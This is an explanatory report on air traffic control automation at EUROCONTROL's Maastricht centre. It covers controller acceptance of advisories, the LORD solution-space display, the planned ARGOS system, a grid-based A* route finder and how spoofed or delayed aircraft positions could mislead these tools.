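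A high refusal rate does not show good supervision, because a controller who refuses a sound turn has to find another solution while the aircraft keep converging, and the replacement may be worse. In MUFASA, controllers took an average of 6.9 seconds to reject an advisory and 4.7 to accept one. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, so the extra 2.2 seconds amounted to about 9 seconds of flight, and the controller still had to carry out an alternative.

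Controllers who keep disagreeing with a tool may also stop using it as intended. Westin describes how controllers used URET, an American conflict-detection aid. They had often found a conflict before URET warned them of it, and they tended to use it instead to replace paper flight strips and amend routes.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose again that 1 advisory in 200 is wrong and that controllers reject 80% of the wrong ones when the style is unfamiliar. Suppose also that a familiar style makes them more willing to accept anything, so that they reject only 62% of wrong advice, while their refusals of sound advice fall by 18.4 percentage points as in MUFASA. Over 20,000 advisories, the number of needless refusals avoided for each additional wrong advisory accepted would be

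$$\frac{19{,}900\times 0.184}{100\times 0.18}\approx 203.$$

Familiar advice would then be worthwhile if 203 needless refusals did more harm than one accepted error. That could be true if controllers usually notice and correct a bad turn within a minute, but not if they are likely to rely on it until an alert sounds. If familiarity helped controllers recognise errors, there would be no trade-off, because they would reject more wrong advice and accept more sound advice. The 62% is invented because neither project reports the real figure.

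Personalised advice has other drawbacks for a control centre. Controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to one another, so centres train them to use similar methods. Software that reinforces each person's habits could make it harder for a colleague to predict what will happen next. CORDIS adds that advice can steer controllers towards one kind of solution. MAHALO's advisories moved only one aircraft, although some controllers preferred to turn both slightly. A system that kept learning from the advice controllers accepted might eventually imitate its own suggestions.

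Westin and colleagues suggest a more limited form of personalisation, in which controllers adjust certain settings, mainly separation distance, in a system that otherwise looks for the best solution. A controller who prefers 8 miles of separation to 6 could then receive turns that keep 8 miles, without the software copying their other habits. This could prevent many needless refusals, but it would not protect against advice based on a false aircraft position.

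## Ecological displays and automation at the Maastricht control centre

The Maastricht centre, run by EUROCONTROL, handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025, or about 5,000 a day, with a record of 5,831 on 4 July (EUROCONTROL, 2026). It uses an ecological display daily and plans to have software control part of its traffic. The display leaves every decision to the controller, whereas the software would make some decisions itself, so a false aircraft position poses a different problem in each case.

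### LORD, the display in service

In March 2024 the centre launched the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD). Its earlier software highlighted possible conflicts, but controllers had to think of the solutions themselves. According to TU Delft (2024), LORD shows them the whole range of safe and unsafe actions. (EUROCONTROL has also used the abbreviation for Leading Optimised Runway Delivery, which Airport Technology describes as a concept for final approach controllers.)

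In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) trace LORD to the solution space diagram. Suppose an aircraft is flying a heading of 090 and a nearby aircraft makes headings from 080 to 105 unsafe. On the diagram, the controller can see that a left turn of 15 degrees would clear the other aircraft and that a right turn would have to be larger. The left turn might lead towards a military area, so the controller still has to choose a turn and instruct the pilot.

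The underlying research came from Delft and reached Maastricht through a former student. The centre's own developers built the operational version, which controllers can adjust to their preferences.

TU Delft, which helped create LORD, describes controllers' decisions with the tool as faster and more intuitive but gives no measurements. No published study has measured whether LORD helps controllers notice or diagnose a fault. EUROCONTROL recorded no significant safety events at the centre in 2025, LORD's first full calendar year in service, but such events are too rare for one year without them to provide much evidence of the display's effect.

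The nearest evidence is the Delft experiment, where explicit links between conflict zones and aircraft produced the benefit. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) describes similar tools at Maastricht, which mark unsafe options in the menus for giving instructions and, on request, highlight the conflicting flights. The highlighting helps a controller see why a heading is marked unsafe. It helps less when a false position makes an unsafe heading look safe, because there is then no conflicting flight to highlight. Participants at Delft could at least trace the zones on either side of a false gap to the aircraft that produced them.

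### ARGOS: simple flights for the software

The centre's planned next system is called ARGOS, short for ATC Real Ground-breaking Operational System. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, it would show the conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and carry them out without a controller under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes software that would support controllers in complex traffic and keep aircraft apart by itself in basic traffic.

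The 2025 edition of the European master plan numbers its levels of automation from 0 to 4. The table uses de Rooij's account of these levels, and it matches them to Maastricht's tools only approximately.

| European level | What the software does | What the controller does | Closest match at Maastricht |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows a solution space or several options | Chooses | LORD |
| 2 | Proposes the best solution and carries it out after approval | Approves it or finds another | ARGOS in complex traffic |
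| 4 | Decides and acts silently within set limits | Supervises when the software asks | ARGOS in basic traffic |

Hendrickx compares two ways of reaching full automation. A centre can automate more and more functions for all flights, in which case controllers go through a stage of mostly monitoring decisions they no longer make. Or it can fully automate a small part of the traffic early and then enlarge that part. Maastricht chose the second. De Rooij sees an advantage in this because controllers stay involved and keep their skills by handling the difficult flights. Supervisors in the MINIMA experiment, by contrast, had almost nothing to do. But the arrangement saves work only if controllers pay less attention to the basic flights.

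A person or a program has to decide which flights are basic. When de Rooij asked Maastricht controllers to rate the complexity of single flights, they disagreed about flights in the middle of the scale but reliably identified the least and most complex ones. The most important factor was whether a flight might get in the way of others. In a later, more realistic simulation, controllers preferred software that sorted flights by these interactions to software that sorted them by traffic flow, and traffic ran slightly more efficiently with the interaction-based software.

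Controllers do not necessarily accept the sorting, though. In *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), six professional controllers chose which flights to delegate to the automation. They trusted it but mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights it should take. They delegated most flights, but only after putting them on direct, conflict-free paths themselves, and kept those that needed a new level or an unusual route.

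Verkade (2026) tested a newer sorting program with two professional controllers in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*. The program consistently gave the more complex flights to the human, but the controllers reassigned many of them and had little trust in either the sorting or the automation. One experiment had six participants and the other had two, so the difference in trust could easily come from the individuals or from the software they used.

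De Rooij deliberately excluded automation failures and uncertain data, which is reasonable for a first look at how to divide the work but leaves a serious gap. If interactions make a flight complex, a false position that hides an interaction also makes the flight look basic. The software would then miss the conflict and keep handling the flight, and the controller would have neither a warning nor a reason to look. At level 4, the software is supposed to request supervision when it leaves its limits, but it cannot do that if bad data place the flight inside them.

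### What ARGOS checks and what it leaves to people

Hendrickx's initial requirements for ARGOS go beyond separation and include routing flights direct to the sector exit where possible, having them climb early and descend late, sequencing them at the exit and keeping solutions stable. Further requirements cover closed military areas and the letters of agreement between neighbouring centres, which set out how flights should cross the boundary. De Rooij's experiments support including these agreements. When the software was not given the same constraints as the controller, conflicts between its flights and the controller's were more likely.

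The required distance between aircraft also increases the further ahead the software predicts, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 at one minute and 8 at eight minutes. The extra distance allows for ordinary prediction errors, but it would not cover the 7.5-mile position error used at Delft.

Errors can arise even when every aircraft's position is correct. The plans for ARGOS include a machine-learning model that predicts vertical rates and speeds from factors such as aircraft type, airline and temperature. If it predicted a climb of 2,000 feet per minute and the aircraft climbed at only 1,500, the aircraft would be 2,000 feet lower than expected after four minutes, which is twice the usual minimum vertical separation. A controller might notice this from the altitude on the label if they were still watching the flight.

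After sending an instruction by data link, which carries text messages to the cockpit, the ground system would compare a new level with the altitude the crew had selected, and a new route with the path the aircraft's computer was set to fly. These checks would detect a wrongly entered level, but not an unsafe turn that the crew had entered correctly.

The route check also depends on equipment that few aircraft have. By de Rooij's figures, about 130 of the 5,500 daily flights at Maastricht (2.4%) set up the necessary connection in 2024. De Rooij expected about 800 (15%) in 2026.

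Hendrickx showed version 2.19 of an ARGOS prototype, and de Rooij still described the shared airspace as a future system in May 2025. EUROCONTROL's January 2026 review of the centre's year reports redesigned airspace and mentions exploring automation, but does not announce the start of automated control. Controllers at Maastricht therefore still check their own plans against a display. Under ARGOS, they would check the software's proposals for complex flights, deal with conflicts between their flights and those the software controls, and take over whatever the software could not solve.

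### A route finder built from the same diagram

A controller who doubts a route proposed by software needs a way to find out how the software produced it. Zou and colleagues designed their algorithm with this in mind. It finds a path across a sector, with up to five intermediate waypoints, by recalculating the solution space for each point from which the path might continue.

The software first covers the sector with a grid of cells 2.5 nautical miles wide. From the aircraft's position it then narrows down the cells that could serve as the next waypoint:

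1. It removes cells that would delay the flight by more than 300 seconds. For an aircraft at 450 knots on a 100-mile route, the remaining cells form an ellipse that reaches about 47 miles to either side at the middle.
2. It removes cells less than 10 miles away, because waypoints too close together are hard to fly, and cells that would need a turn of more than 60 degrees.
3. It marks closed airspace and the conflict zones of other aircraft as obstacles.
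4. It scans outwards as if a lamp stood at the aircraft's position. Obstacles cast shadows, and the aircraft cannot fly straight to a cell in shadow.

The lit cells are the solution space. To choose among them, the software uses A*, a standard search method that gives each cell $n$ a cost,

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the flying time to that cell and $h(n)$ the time from there straight to the exit. On the 100-mile route, a waypoint halfway along and 15 miles to the side has a total of 835 seconds, compared with 800 for the direct path. The software continues from the cell with the lowest total, calculates a new solution space there, and stops when it reaches the exit.

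Zou and colleagues compared three ways of checking for conflicts: calculating the smallest distance between two aircraft, comparing the times at which they occupy the same cells, and drawing conflict zones. They also compared a simpler search, which keeps only one way of arriving at each cell, with a fuller one, which keeps several because the direction of arrival limits where the aircraft can turn next. The table gives the results for 20 aircraft at the same level, planned one after another.

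| Conflict check | Simpler search | Fuller search |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance | 99.60% solved, 7.29 ms | 99.65% solved, 216.34 ms |
| Times in the same cells | 95.20% solved, 12.32 ms | 97.60% solved, 403.48 ms |
| Conflict zones | 98.95% solved, 3.20 ms | 99.20% solved, 91.07 ms |

The fastest version took an average of 3.20 milliseconds per aircraft on an ordinary laptop. Zou and colleagues wanted answers within 100 milliseconds so that a controller could try one idea after another without waiting.

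The success rates are impressive because the traffic was much harder than in a normal sector, with up to about 100 crossings between routes. The test covered 2,000 aircraft (20 in each of 50 scenarios, with and without a closed area), so a rate of 98.95% means 21 failures. In the simulation, those aircraft stayed on their direct routes into conflict. In a control room, they would go to the controller, who would receive a few problems, all of them difficult.

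"No path found" also doesn't mean that no path exists, because fitting the conflict zones to the grid makes them slightly larger than necessary, and neither kind of search explores every possibility. A controller who assumed otherwise might rule out a heading that would have worked.

### Inspectable is not the same as understood

Zou and colleagues call their algorithm interpretable because a person can follow its search on the screen. The display shows the cells it considered, the branches between them and the conflict zones that blocked others. The user can point at a zone to identify the aircraft responsible, the kind of link that helped participants at Delft. Only the conflict-zone version, which is also the fastest, offers this, since the other two checks just mark a cell as reachable or not.

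This goes further than the heat map tested in Toulouse, which did not show which neighbour made a path unsafe. However, Zou and colleagues state that they did not test whether controllers understood the algorithm better. They distinguish whether an algorithm can be inspected from whether people understand it, and leave experiments with controllers to future work. A controller with 30 seconds and other aircraft to manage probably could not go through the whole search, though an engineer investigating an odd route the next morning could.

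Another reason to test the route finder with false positions is that they affect its zones differently from those on the solution space diagram. On the diagram, a neighbouring aircraft shown in the wrong place produces a zone that points the wrong way. The route finder draws its zones on the map where the two aircraft would meet, so a false position moves the zone. In the earlier example, a turboprop, B, is flying east 20 miles north of a jet, A. A's collision course meets B 15 miles east of B's true position. If B's reported position lags by 7.5 miles, the predicted meeting point is only about 5 miles east of B's true position.

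Both points lie on B's route, so even after moving 10 miles the zone is still where a controller would expect a zone for B. To see the error, the controller would have to work out when each aircraft would get there. A display that makes the algorithm's reasoning easier to follow could therefore make this fault harder to spot than it was on the original diagram.

The basic version also searches for the shortest delay, so its routes may pass other aircraft at little more than the minimum distance. Zou and colleagues tried giving separation more weight. With 20 aircraft, one such setting raised the average distance between aircraft from 39.2 to 41.1 miles and the average delay from 13 to 74 seconds. The average distance covers all 190 pairs of aircraft, most of which were never close, so it is a poor measure of how near the closest pair came. A minimum buffer for every pair would protect separation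 more directly, and Zou and colleagues suggest one for uncertain trajectories.

### Jamming, spoofing and the radar check

The Delft researchers attributed the false position in their study to a delayed ADS-B report. Interference with satellite navigation can cause larger and stranger errors, because an aircraft normally broadcasts the position calculated by its satellite receiver. Jamming masks the weak satellite signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position or becomes less accurate. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, and the receiver may calculate a false position without any sign of trouble.

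Ground systems can compare an aircraft's broadcast position with measurements that do not depend on satellites. Radar finds the aircraft's distance from the travel time of a signal and its bearing from the direction of the antenna. A network of receivers can also locate the aircraft from the different times at which its transmission reaches each of them. A radar bearing error of 0.1 degrees shifts the measured position by only 0.17 miles at a distance of 100 miles, so a broadcast position 7.5 miles off should stand out.

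A slow drift takes longer to detect. If the system rejects a broadcast position once it differs from radar by a mile, and a spoofed position drifts by half a mile per minute, the software will use the false position for two minutes. The error stays below a mile during that time, which a sensible buffer can cover. The threshold and the buffer therefore have to match, and a centre that tightened one without the other could leave errors that the buffer does not cover.

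If the software drops the aircraft from its calculation after the rejection, for lack of a reliable position, the conflict zone disappears and the space looks clear. The Zurich controller had the same problem with the disconnected alert before the Überlingen collision. The display should either use the radar position or mark the aircraft as missing from the calculation.

Interference can also affect many aircraft at once, whereas at Delft only one was in the wrong place. If spoofing shifts two aircraft by the same distance in the same direction, the conflict zones between them remain correct, but those involving an unaffected third aircraft are wrong. A controller who checked one pair and found it consistent could wrongly conclude that the rest were correct too.

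Finally, the aircraft may steer by the false position. Radar would then show it leaving its route while the pilot's instruments showed it on course, much like the route deviation in the Toulouse study. The planned ARGOS route check might not help, because the aircraft's computer could still hold the correct route. The controller would need to trust the radar over the pilot and the data link, and give the pilot headings to fly.

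Zou and colleagues mention disturbances to navigation and surveillance only in connection with space weather, and suggest that the software could treat affected regions as areas to avoid. This would work only after someone had identified the region, so it would not help the first aircraft to report a false position.

### Certification and responsibility

Zou and colleagues cite the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2023 roadmap for AI, among other works, for the view that operators must be able to understand and supervise a system's solutions. Their algorithm is a reasonable step towards that, but whether controllers can understand it remains untested.

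Certification is one reason for choosing a conventional search over machine learning. The search always produces the same route for the same traffic, so an investigator can repeat it and follow each step. De Rooij reports that even conventional software for solving conflicts has been difficult to certify, because nobody can prove that its solutions are always safe. The law is also an obstacle, because the executive controller is ultimately responsible for the traffic and software may not yet make and carry out decisions.

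Hendrickx expects ARGOS to shift liability from individual operators towards organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence towards defective products. That seems fair if controllers no longer check basic flights, because they can hardly be negligent about a turn they were not meant to check. A spoofed position would still be a difficult case, because the controller might have done nothing wrong and the software might have calculated correctly. Investigators would have to establish who was responsible for checking the position.
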